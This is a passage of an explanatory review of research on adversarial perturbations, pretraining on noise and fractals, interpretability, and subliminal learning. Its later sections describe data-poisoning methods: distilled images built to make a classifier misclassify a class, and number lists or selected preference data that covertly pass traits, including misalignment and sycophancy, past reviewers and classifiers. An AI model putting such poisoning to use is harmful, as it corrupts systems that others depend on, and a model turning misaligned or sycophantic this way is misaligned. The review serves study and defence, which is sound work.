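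They also tested deeper networks on real datasets. The table gives accuracies on unaltered test images when the attack limited the total change.

| Dataset | Perturbed real images, random targets | Perturbed real images, next class | Perturbed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The network learned something about digits and clothes from perturbed noise, but nothing about the photographs in CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for the network to learn features that work on photographs.

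*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the least realistic assumptions. The training images no longer have to be nearly perpendicular, the perturbations can be of any size, and training can stop at any time. However, the network must be so wide that the behaviour of most hidden units hardly changes during training. The perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of training images, with larger weights for images that the network treats as similar to the one being perturbed.

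In the second theorem, Kumano and colleagues show that the two networks classify an image the same way if simplified formulas for their outputs give values that have the same sign and are far enough from zero. The signs would always match if the network treated all pairs of images as equally similar. It doesn't do so for real images, so the condition has to be checked on the data, as they did with MNIST.

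### Other explanations since 2025

Recent papers mostly accept the relabelling result but disagree about its cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is still no consensus on why adversarial perturbations exist. They attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, if twenty unrelated features each overlap with "whiskers" by 0.1, activating each by 0.5 adds 1 to the whiskers signal, although the image contains no whiskers.

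On this account, perturbations look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, and a new network can learn from them because each of those features is useful. Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and that training these networks to resist perturbations reduced superposition. Their explanation of the relabelling result is a hypothesis, and they did not repeat that experiment.

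Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric explanation of why small perturbations are enough to fool a network. They generated images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class, and estimated that these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network assigns to any other class. This does not explain why training on such perturbations should help with real photographs.

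Crawford and colleagues accept the idea of non-robust features but find that it explains only some successful attacks. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked network and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average of their outputs. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, about 40% of successful perturbations hardly affected this average. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. Weak attacks therefore often exploit quirks of a single network, while stronger ones mostly change features that several networks use.

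They also re-examined an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from a dataset. The method uses a network trained to resist perturbations, and adjusts unrelated images until the network's internal features for them match its features for the original photographs. In the replication, an ordinary network trained on the new images classified 42.2% of test images correctly under attacks of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on ordinary photographs. Under attacks of size 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, while the network used to make the images classified 61.6% correctly.

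Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the answers of other networks trained on the same images. Non-robust features had returned, although the method was supposed to remove them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on both the dataset and how a network processes its images, because one network can build a fragile feature from the same pixels that another uses for a robust one.

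## Artificial noise images as a first stage of training

A network can also start its training on computer-generated images that depict nothing, with no teacher, optimised pixels or learned labels involved. These images contain no information about dogs or digits, so the network can't learn to recognise either from them. It learns the task in a second stage, from real labelled photographs. When researchers say that such a network learned from noise, they mean that the first stage gave it better starting weights than random ones. This is a much weaker claim than saying that students classified digits after training only on noise.

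Researchers usually measure the benefit with a linear probe or with fine-tuning. A linear probe tests the features directly because it leaves the weights from the first stage unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and so tests the first stage only as a starting point. Either result means little unless we compare it with results from the same network trained without a first stage, and from one whose first stage used real photographs.

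### Noise with some of the structure of photographs

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) designed artificial images based on known statistics of photographs. In a photograph, broad changes in brightness are stronger than fine ones. Their strength at spatial frequency f (the number of light-dark cycles across the image) falls roughly as 1/f^α, with α usually between 0.5 and 2. In noise with independent pixels, α is 0. Photographs also have typical mixtures of colours, and sharp local changes, such as edges, are rare but strong.

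Some of their images were random noise adjusted to have one or more of these properties. Others were "dead leaves" images, made of random overlapping shapes, or the output of an image generator with random weights.

The images had no labels, so the first stage used contrastive learning. The network receives two random crops of the same image and learns to give them more similar features than it gives to crops of different images. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet after this training.

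| First stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with the frequencies, colours and edge statistics of photographs | 35.3% |
| Untrained image generator | 38.1% |
| Four kinds of artificial image together | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet's own photographs | 67.5% |

The best artificial mixture gave about 70% of the improvement that photographs of places did, though it contained four times as many images as any single artificial set.

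Later work did better by using more varied images. *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (2022) collected 21,000 short graphics programs, each drawing its own kind of abstract pattern. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained a network on blends of such patterns and never on real images. To classify a photograph, they found the labelled photographs with the most similar features and took the most common label. This gave 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.8% for random weights and 47.3% for a network trained on photographs of places.

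The network trained on patterns scored 75.2% on flowers, against 59.5% for the one trained on places. The pattern-trained network's main weakness was failing to treat the parts of an object as belonging together. For example, it gave the dial and the pointer of a weighing scale quite different features, and so matched the scale to other objects with similar-looking parts. It had never trained on scales, so it had little way to learn which parts form one.

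### Fractals sorted by formula

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, gave their artificial images labels. Each image is a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself, and its label is the formula that produced it. A formula consists of two to eight rules, each of which moves a point (x, y) to

(ax + by + e, cx + dy + f).

A program starts at one point, repeatedly picks a rule at random, applies it and draws a dot at the result. If there are three rules, and each moves the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle, the dots form a triangle made of ever smaller triangles. Kataoka and colleagues drew the numbers a to f at random for each formula, and varied them somewhat to get many images with the same label. They first trained the network to name the formula used for each image, then fine-tuned it on photographs.

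| First stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 62.7% | 76.1% |
| Fractals, 1,000 formulas | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Fractals, 10,000 formulas | 94.1% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Photographs of places | 94.2% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 96.8% | 84.6% | – |

The labels mattered as well as the images. When a clustering method assigned the fractals' labels instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 57.0%, lower than with no first stage of training.

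The network learned to classify photographs mostly during fine-tuning, the second stage. It still reached 72.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the first layer frozen, but only 24.7% with all five groups of layers frozen. This shows that the early features were useful for photographs, but the later ones had to change.

### One fractal instead of a million

Fractal training needs very few images. In *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images*, Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues (2023) used one image per formula. Networks first trained on 21,000 fractals matched or beat networks first trained on 14 million photographs when both were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

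*Scaling Backwards* (Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues, 2024) used only a single fractal. The researchers made 1,000 versions of it by very slightly changing the numbers in its formula, then trained a network to identify which version it had received. People can't tell most of the versions apart. After fine-tuning, the network scored 84.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 64.2% without a first stage and 85.5% after a first stage on ImageNet. "A single fractal" is a little misleading because the network trained on 1,000 different images, which the training procedure also cropped and blended at random.

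Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the changes. It was highest when the range for each number was 0.1 wide. With a range of 0.01, accuracy fell to 19.9%, and with 0.001 it fell to 1.2%, which is about chance for 100 classes.

They tried the same method with noise, making slightly different versions by changing the settings of the random distribution. Gaussian noise gave 1.1% and uniform noise 2.0%, far worse than skipping the first stage. They conclude that the image has to contain a structured shape. But the fractal with the smallest changes failed in the same way, so the noise may have failed because the network couldn't distinguish its versions. In another test, a fractal that looked like Gaussian noise gave 81.3%. Comparing that fractal with real noise by eye would give no reason to expect such different results.

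### Edges, spatial correlation and variety

The simplest way to test a property is to add it to one kind of image and change nothing else. *Shaping Useful Noise* (Choi, Torralba and colleagues, 2026) reports linear-probe results for several such changes on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead leaves | rotate the squares at random | 38.6% | 40.9% |
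| Noise with the frequencies of photographs | add realistic colours | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| The same noise with realistic colours | add realistic edge statistics | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| Untrained generator | add fine detail and edge-like filters | 35.3% | 39.6% |

A finding by Baradad and colleagues explains the first row. A network trained on upright squares responded only to horizontal and vertical structure, whereas edges in photographs run in all directions.

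Contrastive learning depends on spatial correlation, because two separate crops of independent noise have nothing in common for the network to learn. The exact amount of correlation seems less important, since Baradad and colleagues found only a weak link between accuracy and α across their datasets, as long as α was in the range of photographs. Crops can also differ too much, and accuracy was highest when the variation within each image was moderate.

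Variety had a large effect. When Kataoka and colleagues raised the number of formulas from 16 to 1,000, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 16 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised their ImageNet score from 30.7% to 37.9% by blending patterns in irregular regions. Variety helped even with the single fractal, where 16 versions gave 78.7% on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 gave 84.2%.

The variety of artificial images can matter more than their realism. Baradad and colleagues measured how many real photographs had a similar artificial image, and how many artificial images resembled a real photograph. Accuracy tended to rise with the first measure (a correlation of 0.83) and fall with the second (−0.67). Images from a video game, for example, look realistic but cover only a small part of what photographs show. Among datasets that covered real photographs equally well, the more realistic ones did slightly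 better. Because the datasets differ in many ways, these correlations are weaker evidence than the direct changes in the table.

Choi and colleagues propose a single measure that combines some of these properties. It uses a model that estimates how probable an image would be among real photographs. Simple scenes get high scores and dense textures get low ones, so real photographs cover a wide range. Across nine image sources, linear-probe accuracy tended to be lower when an artificial set's range of scores differed more from the real range (rank correlation −0.87). An older measure based on image features predicted accuracy almost as well, with an average error of 0.91 points compared with 0.82. The new measure also fails when comparing different kinds of image. The noise with all three statistics matched photographs far better than the rotated squares did, but gave lower accuracy.

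### A first stage on random labels

Even labels chosen by coin toss can give a network useful starting weights, if the images have some structure. Suppose a linear model starts from zero and takes a few small steps on N images, with random labels of 1 or −1. Its weights are then roughly

η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N).

If we repeat this many times with new labels and images, the weights average to zero. But their variance in any direction is about Nη² times the variance of the images in that direction, assuming the images average to zero. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the images have a variance of 1.8 in the direction where both pixels brighten together, and 0.2 in the direction where one brightens as the other darkens. The variance of the weights is therefore nine times as large in the first direction. If the pixels were independent,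 the images would have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the variance of the weights would also be the same in both.

Maennel and colleagues prove that this alignment also occurs in the first layer of deeper networks, for Gaussian inputs and any number of training steps. So noise whose pixels are independent and have equal variance can't give the first layer any preferred direction in this way.

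One study tested whether training networks on some of CIFAR-10's images with random labels sped up later training on different images from the same dataset. The first stage can speed up training just by making the weights larger, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small network, they then replaced the learned first-layer filters with random ones that had the same variances and correlations. This reproduced almost all of the remaining speed-up, so the exact filters hardly mattered.

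Suitable starting weights could also be calculated from the images, without training on random labels. When three layers started with these weights, test accuracy after 100 steps of training on real labels was 40%, compared with 31% without them. After 1,000 steps the gain was only three points, 56% compared with 53%.

When training on random labels slowed later learning, the harm came from the later layers. Soon after the switch to the new task, many units in these layers stopped responding to almost all images, which left the network with less usable capacity. The effect was smaller in wider networks. In the paper's main example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after training on random labels, whether learning had sped up or slowed down.

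### Whether the first stage needs images

*Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the artificial images with sequences of nested brackets. It used vision transformers, which normally divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In the first stage, the network instead received a fixed random list of numbers for each type of bracket. It had to fill in missing closing brackets, which requires tracking which brackets are still open.

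This first stage raised later accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.5% to 72.0%. When the brackets were in random order, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so the benefit came from the nesting. Keeping only the last four layers from the first stage preserved nearly all of the gain, while keeping only the first four preserved almost none. Brackets therefore seem to help in a different way from fractals, since the early layers were the most useful after training on fractals. Making the first stage too long reduced the benefit.

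### Whether the advantage survives at scale

A first stage matters most when real labelled images are scarce. The table gives the results for a second stage that used all of ImageNet and adjusted every weight.

| Study | First stage | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataoka and colleagues | fractals, 10,000 formulas | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Nakamura and colleagues (2024) | one fractal, 21,000 versions | 79.8% | 82.1% |
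| Shinnick and colleagues | fractals, short first stage | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Shinnick and colleagues | brackets, short first stage | 77.5% | 79.2% |

Kataoka and colleagues used an older type of network, and training it first on photographs of places lowered its accuracy as much as training it first on fractals, so the drop may have had little to do with fractals. The vision transformers kept a small advantage on ImageNet, where training first on the single fractal added 2.3 points. It added 20 points on CIFAR-100, though that network was smaller.

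The single fractal also did slightly better than 14 million real photographs, which gave 81.8%. But the photographs added only two points, so this test could show only small differences between first stages. Linear probes, which can't improve poor features, show a much larger gap between artificial images and photographs.

Shinnick and colleagues used only 1% of the training budget for brackets, and the network then matched ordinary training with 28% fewer ImageNet examples. After they fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained networks on smaller datasets, an advantage of 0.1 to 1.7 points remained. *Procedural Core* (2026) reduces the computation this method needs by training one small network on abstract sequences and expanding its weights to fit larger networks, so the first stage doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

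Fractals can still be a poor starting point. In Shinnick and colleagues' tests, a short first stage on fractals lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.5% to 64.6%. Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) write in *FDSML* that networks trained to name a fractal's formula tend to rely on small local textures and can be sensitive to blur. The team used more varied fractals and trained the network to judge which of two fractals had a formula closer to that of a third. After fine-tuning, the top result was the right car model in 78.4% of searches, up from 56.2%.

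## Whether unreadable training data makes a network unexplainable

If images that mean nothing to people can teach a network to recognise digits, it may seem that people could never explain the resulting network. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Explaining a network means describing what it computes in concepts people have.
2. Some data that trains a network well contains no such concepts.
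3. A network learns only what its data contains.

It would follow that nobody can explain such a network in concepts people have.

Explaining a network can mean describing what the finished network computes or how training led it to compute that. Unreadable training data doesn't necessarily make the finished network unexplainable, because a network can be simple even if its training history is baffling.

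### One network from two kinds of data

What a network learns from an image also depends on the image's label and the network's starting weights. In the four-pixel example of distillation, one training step on an image that looked like neither diagonal gave the weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Anyone can see from these weights that the model adds up the brightness of one diagonal, subtracts that of the other and halves the result. But the step produced them only from the starting weights that the image was made for. Li and colleagues' student likewise learned digits from noise only when it shared its teacher's starting weights.

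Phuong and Lampert's proof about linear students gives an even clearer counterexample. If a linear teacher learns from real digits and a linear student learns to copy its outputs on enough static, the student can end up with exactly the same weights. Any explanation of the teacher then also explains the student. Since the same network can come from both kinds of data, people's ability to read the training data doesn't determine whether they can explain the network.

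Deep networks rarely match this closely. *NeRN* (2022) describes a small network that learns to output the weights of a larger one. Trained with uniform noise as the only input images, it produced a copy of a ResNet-20 that scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for the original. But training also compared the copy's weights directly with the original's, and without the noise the copy still scored 90.2%, so the noise contributed little. Brockers and colleagues' best student matched its teacher's accuracy after training on noise, but its hidden layers had started from unrelated weights, so an explanation of what the teacher's individual hidden units do might not apply to the student.

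If we correct the premise to say that a network learns only what its images, labels and starting weights contain together, the argument needs a case where all three together contain no human concepts. Static labeled with the outputs of a network trained on digits isn't such a case, because those outputs depend on what that network learned from digits.

### Meanings that analysis can find

Showing that some training data contains no human concepts is also hard, because a concept can be present without being visible. For example, Yang and colleagues found some evidence linking an unreadable distilled image to yellow cars.

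The faint perturbations that fool classifiers may also have meaningful parts. Gorton and Lewis examined a ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the last group of layers, ordinary photographs activated about 126 features on average, while photographs altered by a strong attack activated about 351. This fits their view that a perturbation changes many overlapping features at once, but they didn't show that each feature they counted stood for something a person would recognise.

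*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives another reason to doubt that fragile, non-robust features are meaningless. It reports that a classifier trained on data where only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful. The two kinds of feature must therefore be linked inside the network. Robust features are usually much easier to interpret, so non-robust ones may be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest.

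People can sometimes anticipate a network's mistakes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label well above chance. Choosing from a list of labels is much easier than explaining a classifier, but the images can't have been entirely meaningless to the participants.

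### Patterns people can describe but not see

Ilyas and colleagues give a better argument than the one from unreadable data, and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They say that methods that make explanations clearer by favouring natural-looking pictures hide features the network uses. They conclude that to get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful, developers would have to build human assumptions about which features matter into training.

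Even a network trained on ordinary, readable photographs may rely on features people can't perceive. Some evidence comes from feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels until one unit in the network responds strongly. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) notes that the plain version of this method produces nothing meaningful for standard networks, perhaps because they rely on imperceptible features, but works for networks trained to resist perturbations.

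Ilyas and colleagues mathematically analyse a simplified case with two classes, whose average images are μ and −μ. In each class, the pixel values follow a bell curve around the average. If the pixels vary independently, the best classifier gives each pixel a weight equal to its value in μ divided by its variance.

Suppose one pixel has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and a second has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero, so the pixels are equally good evidence of the class. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. A person comparing the two average images would notice the first pixel, but the classifier is ten times as sensitive to changes in the second.

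Training the classifier to resist perturbations has the same effect as replacing each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. If λ is 1, the variances become about 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.09. The second weight is now about a quarter of the first instead of ten times as large, which is much closer to what a person would see in the images. But accuracy on unaltered images falls from about 92% to 85%, because the classifier now makes little use of the second pixel.

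However, the original classifier is also easy to explain. It adds the first pixel to ten times the second and checks whether the total is positive. Anyone can understand this rule, even though nobody would notice a change of 0.1 in the second pixel. People have concepts of averages and correlations as well as of ears and tails. Ilyas and colleagues' results therefore rule out explanations that only point to what a person can see in a picture, but not explanations in words or formulas.

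The main difficulty in explaining a network trained on unreadable data is the length of the explanation. If the network relies on thousands of irregular patterns, each spread over thousands of pixels, the shortest accurate description may be about as long as the list of weights.

### Whether the responsible structure has a short explanation

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that subliminal learning in language models may involve structure with no short description. They made a teacher model favour an animal either by putting an instruction in its system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, or by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal features. For each animal, they collected 30,000 of the teacher's continuations of number sequences and discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of integers. After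 training on these lists, a copy of the original model named the animal as its favourite more often.

The numbers might reflect meaningful associations. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the link between cats and certain numbers might be an accident of the model's weights, which the student shares because it is a copy of the same model.

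Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the original model's weights and used the result as the starting point for both teacher and student. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma 2B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, where they left the attention weights unchanged. They reasoned that the noise would obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental ones, which teacher and student would share.

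Over ten random seeds, the noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* on the conference's website gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is the same in both versions.

Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental structure plays a key part, and that if the relevant structure is noise, "compressive explanations of that structure may not exist". A list of random numbers, for example, usually has no description shorter than the list itself.

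The experiment is suggestive but inconclusive. Noise may make a model's outputs more sensitive to any internal change, including a meaningful one, and that sensitivity could also strengthen the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe tested only two models and one way of adding noise, usually with eight animals. They acknowledge that noise may not be the driving factor in the original models.

Even if they are right, only the link between an animal and particular numbers lacks a short explanation. This may prevent us from giving a detailed account of how the student acquired its preference, but we can still say that the student now prefers owls and explain in general terms how it learned to. For the digit classifiers, Kitkana and Arora traced the student's progress to a slight overlap between two gradients without finding meaning in any noise image.

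It is less clear how well researchers can explain what changed inside the student. When the teacher had a steering vector, Hadley and Gultepe found that the student's features had shifted in nearly the same direction as the vector, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. For a student that had learned to like cats, the words most closely associated with this shift included "Cats" and "CAT". When the teacher had a system prompt, they found no such match, and the associated words were mostly unrelated to the animal, although the students' preferences changed just as clearly. They also trained a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, but it didn't reliably pass on the preference.

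*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports nearly the opposite for prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues measured how a system prompt changed a model's average features on number tasks, and treated this change as a vector. The students' features shifted in a similar direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's shift removed over half of the preference. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned the preferences that a vector alone could produce in the original model.

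Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector taken from the request "Tell me about" an animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the prompt that had given the teacher its preference. This difference doesn't explain why training a vector directly on the numbers failed. But the two groups also used different training settings and mostly different models, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that one vector explains everything.

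Li and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the signal is simple. They trained a language model to match only two to five of the 3,584 numbers in the internal features of a teacher model that prefers cats. The trained model still chose cats 50 to 63% of the time, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. However, a few numbers per example can add up to a lot of information over many examples, so this doesn't prove that the signal has a short description.

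### Interpretability tools on the finished networks

Few studies have applied interpretability tools to image classifiers trained on noise or distilled images. The most striking related result comes from Asano and Saeed's student network, which trained on patches of one city photograph. Feature visualisation of its outputs produced a recognisable panda, and a "lifeboat" image much like one from an ordinarily trained network. But a city photograph isn't noise, and their ImageNet student trained on noise never beat chance, so there was no working classifier to examine.

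Similar feature visualisations are also weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled natural images. They also found that standard networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images.

*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) found that a teacher network for digit recognition and a student trained without real images had similar first-layer filters. Here too, the student's training images were at least partly readable. An image generator produced them, and averaging them within each class gave patterns that resembled the digits.

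*MIM4DD* (2023) comes closer to the question by comparing networks trained on real and distilled images layer by layer. It uses centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar a layer's representations are for each pair of images, then how closely those similarities match between two layers. Networks trained on images from the paper's own distillation method matched the real-data networks more closely than those trained on images from trajectory matching. But each network processed its own dataset, so the score partly reflects how similar the datasets were. A match between two layers also doesn't show what either one represents.

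Tools can find traces of unreadable data in language models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 student models trained only on numbers represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This shift appeared whether the teacher loved, hated or merely thought about owls or the colour crimson, so the measurement could reveal the subject of the teacher's trait but not the teacher's attitude to that subject.

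A network can also be hard to explain when its training data is easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then trained student models on these models' transcripts, which showed the habits openly, and matched the students to the original models on how often each habit appeared. Each student came from a different base model than its teacher to avoid subliminal learning. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for the original models but only 16.3% for the students.

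## What reading the training data can and cannot rule out

Reviewers often read a dataset before anyone trains a network on it. If they find nothing harmful, it is tempting to conclude that training on the data is safe. The argument needs two premises:

1. The reviewers read the data and found nothing harmful.
2. If some data can make a network harmful, a careful reader can find the harm in the data.

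An example's training signal depends on the network's weights as well as on the example, and the finished network also depends on all the other examples. The second premise leaves this out because it assumes that harm is a property of the examples.

In the four-pixel model, training on a correctly labeled picture can make the model's answer wrong, depending on its starting weights. With the weights (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the model outputs 1 for the diagonal (1, 0, 0, 1) and −1 for the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0). Suppose we train it for one step on a brighter picture of the second diagonal, (0, 2, 2, 0), with the correct label, −1. The model's output for this picture is −2, which is below the label, so training with squared loss raises it. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the model outputs 1 for both diagonals. If a model with zero weights takes the same step,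 it outputs −2 for the second diagonal, which has the right sign.

The picture and its label are correct in both cases, yet the step ruins one model and helps the other. This isn't a realistic attack, because the damage comes from an oversized step, but no reader could have predicted the damage from the picture alone.

### What a reviewer can find

Reading works well when the harm is in the example itself. A reviewer can find instructions for building a weapon, a photograph of a dog labeled "cat", or somebody's home address, no matter which network will train on the data. Private data is a partial exception, since Zhao and Zhang found a generated image that looked nothing like a private image but produced nearly the same outputs from a teacher network.

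Readable examples can also have effects well beyond their subject. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on risky financial advice, and it became broadly misaligned, so its answers to other questions also went against what its developers wanted. A reviewer might not foresee this effect, but could see that the advice was bad and remove it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an automated version of this kind of review. A language model reads each training example and judges whether training on many similar ones would contribute to broad misalignment. The procedure then drops the examples the model flags. This can work only if the text of an example contains some clue to its effect.

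### Distilled images as an attack

Dataset distillation can produce images that damage a network instead of teaching it a task. Wang and colleagues started with accurate classifiers and optimised a few images so that a single training step on them would make a classifier mistake one chosen class for another. The outer loss was the usual loss on real images, but with the attacked class relabelled as the target class, so the optimised images also had to preserve accuracy on the other classes.

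Wang and colleagues optimised the images on 2,000 trained networks and tested them on others, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the target network's exact weights. The attacker would need to control the training data for only one step. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an attack could work against systems that keep learning from new data.

For comparison, the classifier also took one training step on the same number of real images, with the attacked class mislabelled as the target class. On MNIST, some of these sets changed the classifier's answers about as well as the distilled images did, but on CIFAR-10 the distilled images were far more effective. A reviewer would notice the mislabelled digits. Distilled images are harder to judge because a person has no obvious way to tell whether they were optimised to teach a classifier all ten classes or to make it misclassify one.

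Accepting only real photographs with correct labels would stop both attacks. It might not stop an attack that follows from Nakkiran's argument about adversarial perturbations. In that attack, every photograph looks normal and has the right label but contains a faint pattern from another class.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Some of the clearest cases of harmful data that looks harmless come from language models. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues and a later one by Hadley and Gultepe, a student model came to prefer its teacher's favourite animal after training only on filtered lists of numbers that the teacher had generated.

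Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. In a typical example, the user asks the model to continue 145, 267, 389, and it answers 412, 533, 654. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats may later answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

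*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports similar results with computer code and paraphrased text instead of numbers. The technology news site The Decoder reports that models in the original study also passed on misalignment, and that AI classifiers could not reliably detect the hidden traits in the data.

Even knowing the teacher's trait isn't enough to tell what the student will learn. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much more likely each of the 30 became in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, at least one other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

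That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because chance alone would put one of the 29 other traits ahead in about 870 of 900 tests. The teacher's own trait therefore did much better than a random one. The other traits that gained were often closely related to it. Still, someone who tested the student only for a love of emerald could miss a larger change in another trait.

### Where the signal might be

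Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a list of numbers can carry a preference. Language models write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated number such as "087" more likely. This can happen because a model computes the scores of all its tokens from a much shorter list of features, so it can't adjust each score separately.

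Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that students still learned the trait when they trained only on tokens that weren't entangled. They traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when training skipped these tokens. A reader can't pick them out, because one three-digit number looks as arbitrary as another. Finding them requires comparing several teachers' predictions.

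*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested this explanation by estimating how much each token influenced the student. For most animals, the tokens with the most influence were mainly divergence tokens. Training on the top 10% of tokens by influence, with the divergence tokens removed, did not reproduce the effect. The explanation worked less well for OLMo, another open model.

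The steering-vector account describes what changes inside the student. Blank and colleagues found that students learned a steered teacher's vector even when it was random, but their preferences changed only if the vector had a meaning for the model. This fits their finding that students mostly learn the animal preferences that a vector alone can produce. The vector for peacocks worked, but the student needed more training to learn that preference. It had learned nothing after two passes through the data but had learned the preference after ten.

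These last two accounts are compatible, because divergence tokens could carry the signal in the data and the student could learn a steering vector from them.

### Ordinary examples chosen for a hidden effect

Selecting examples from existing datasets can be enough to produce a hidden effect. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) did this with preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and one is marked as better. They selected subsets that would push a model towards a chosen trait. Models trained on these subsets acquired particular preferences, took on a persona, or replied in a language that did not appear in the data. The same subset worked on models with different architectures, so this method doesn't depend on a shared base model.

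*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for harmful traits. Selected subsets of a public preference dataset made several student models more misaligned or more sycophantic (more inclined to tell people what they want to hear). Random subsets of the same data had less effect.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with a log-linear model, in which the logarithms of a model's probabilities depend approximately linearly on a limited number of hidden features. Lecture notes from MIT describe how weak correlations in the data can add up on this account. Suppose each example moves a model by 0.01 towards a trait, and also by 1 at random, towards or away from it. After 100 examples, the consistent part adds up to 1 and the random part typically to about 10, so the random part hides the trait. After a million examples, the consistent part is 10,000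 and the random part is typically about 1,000. A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time has almost no chance of noticing a tendency of 0.01.

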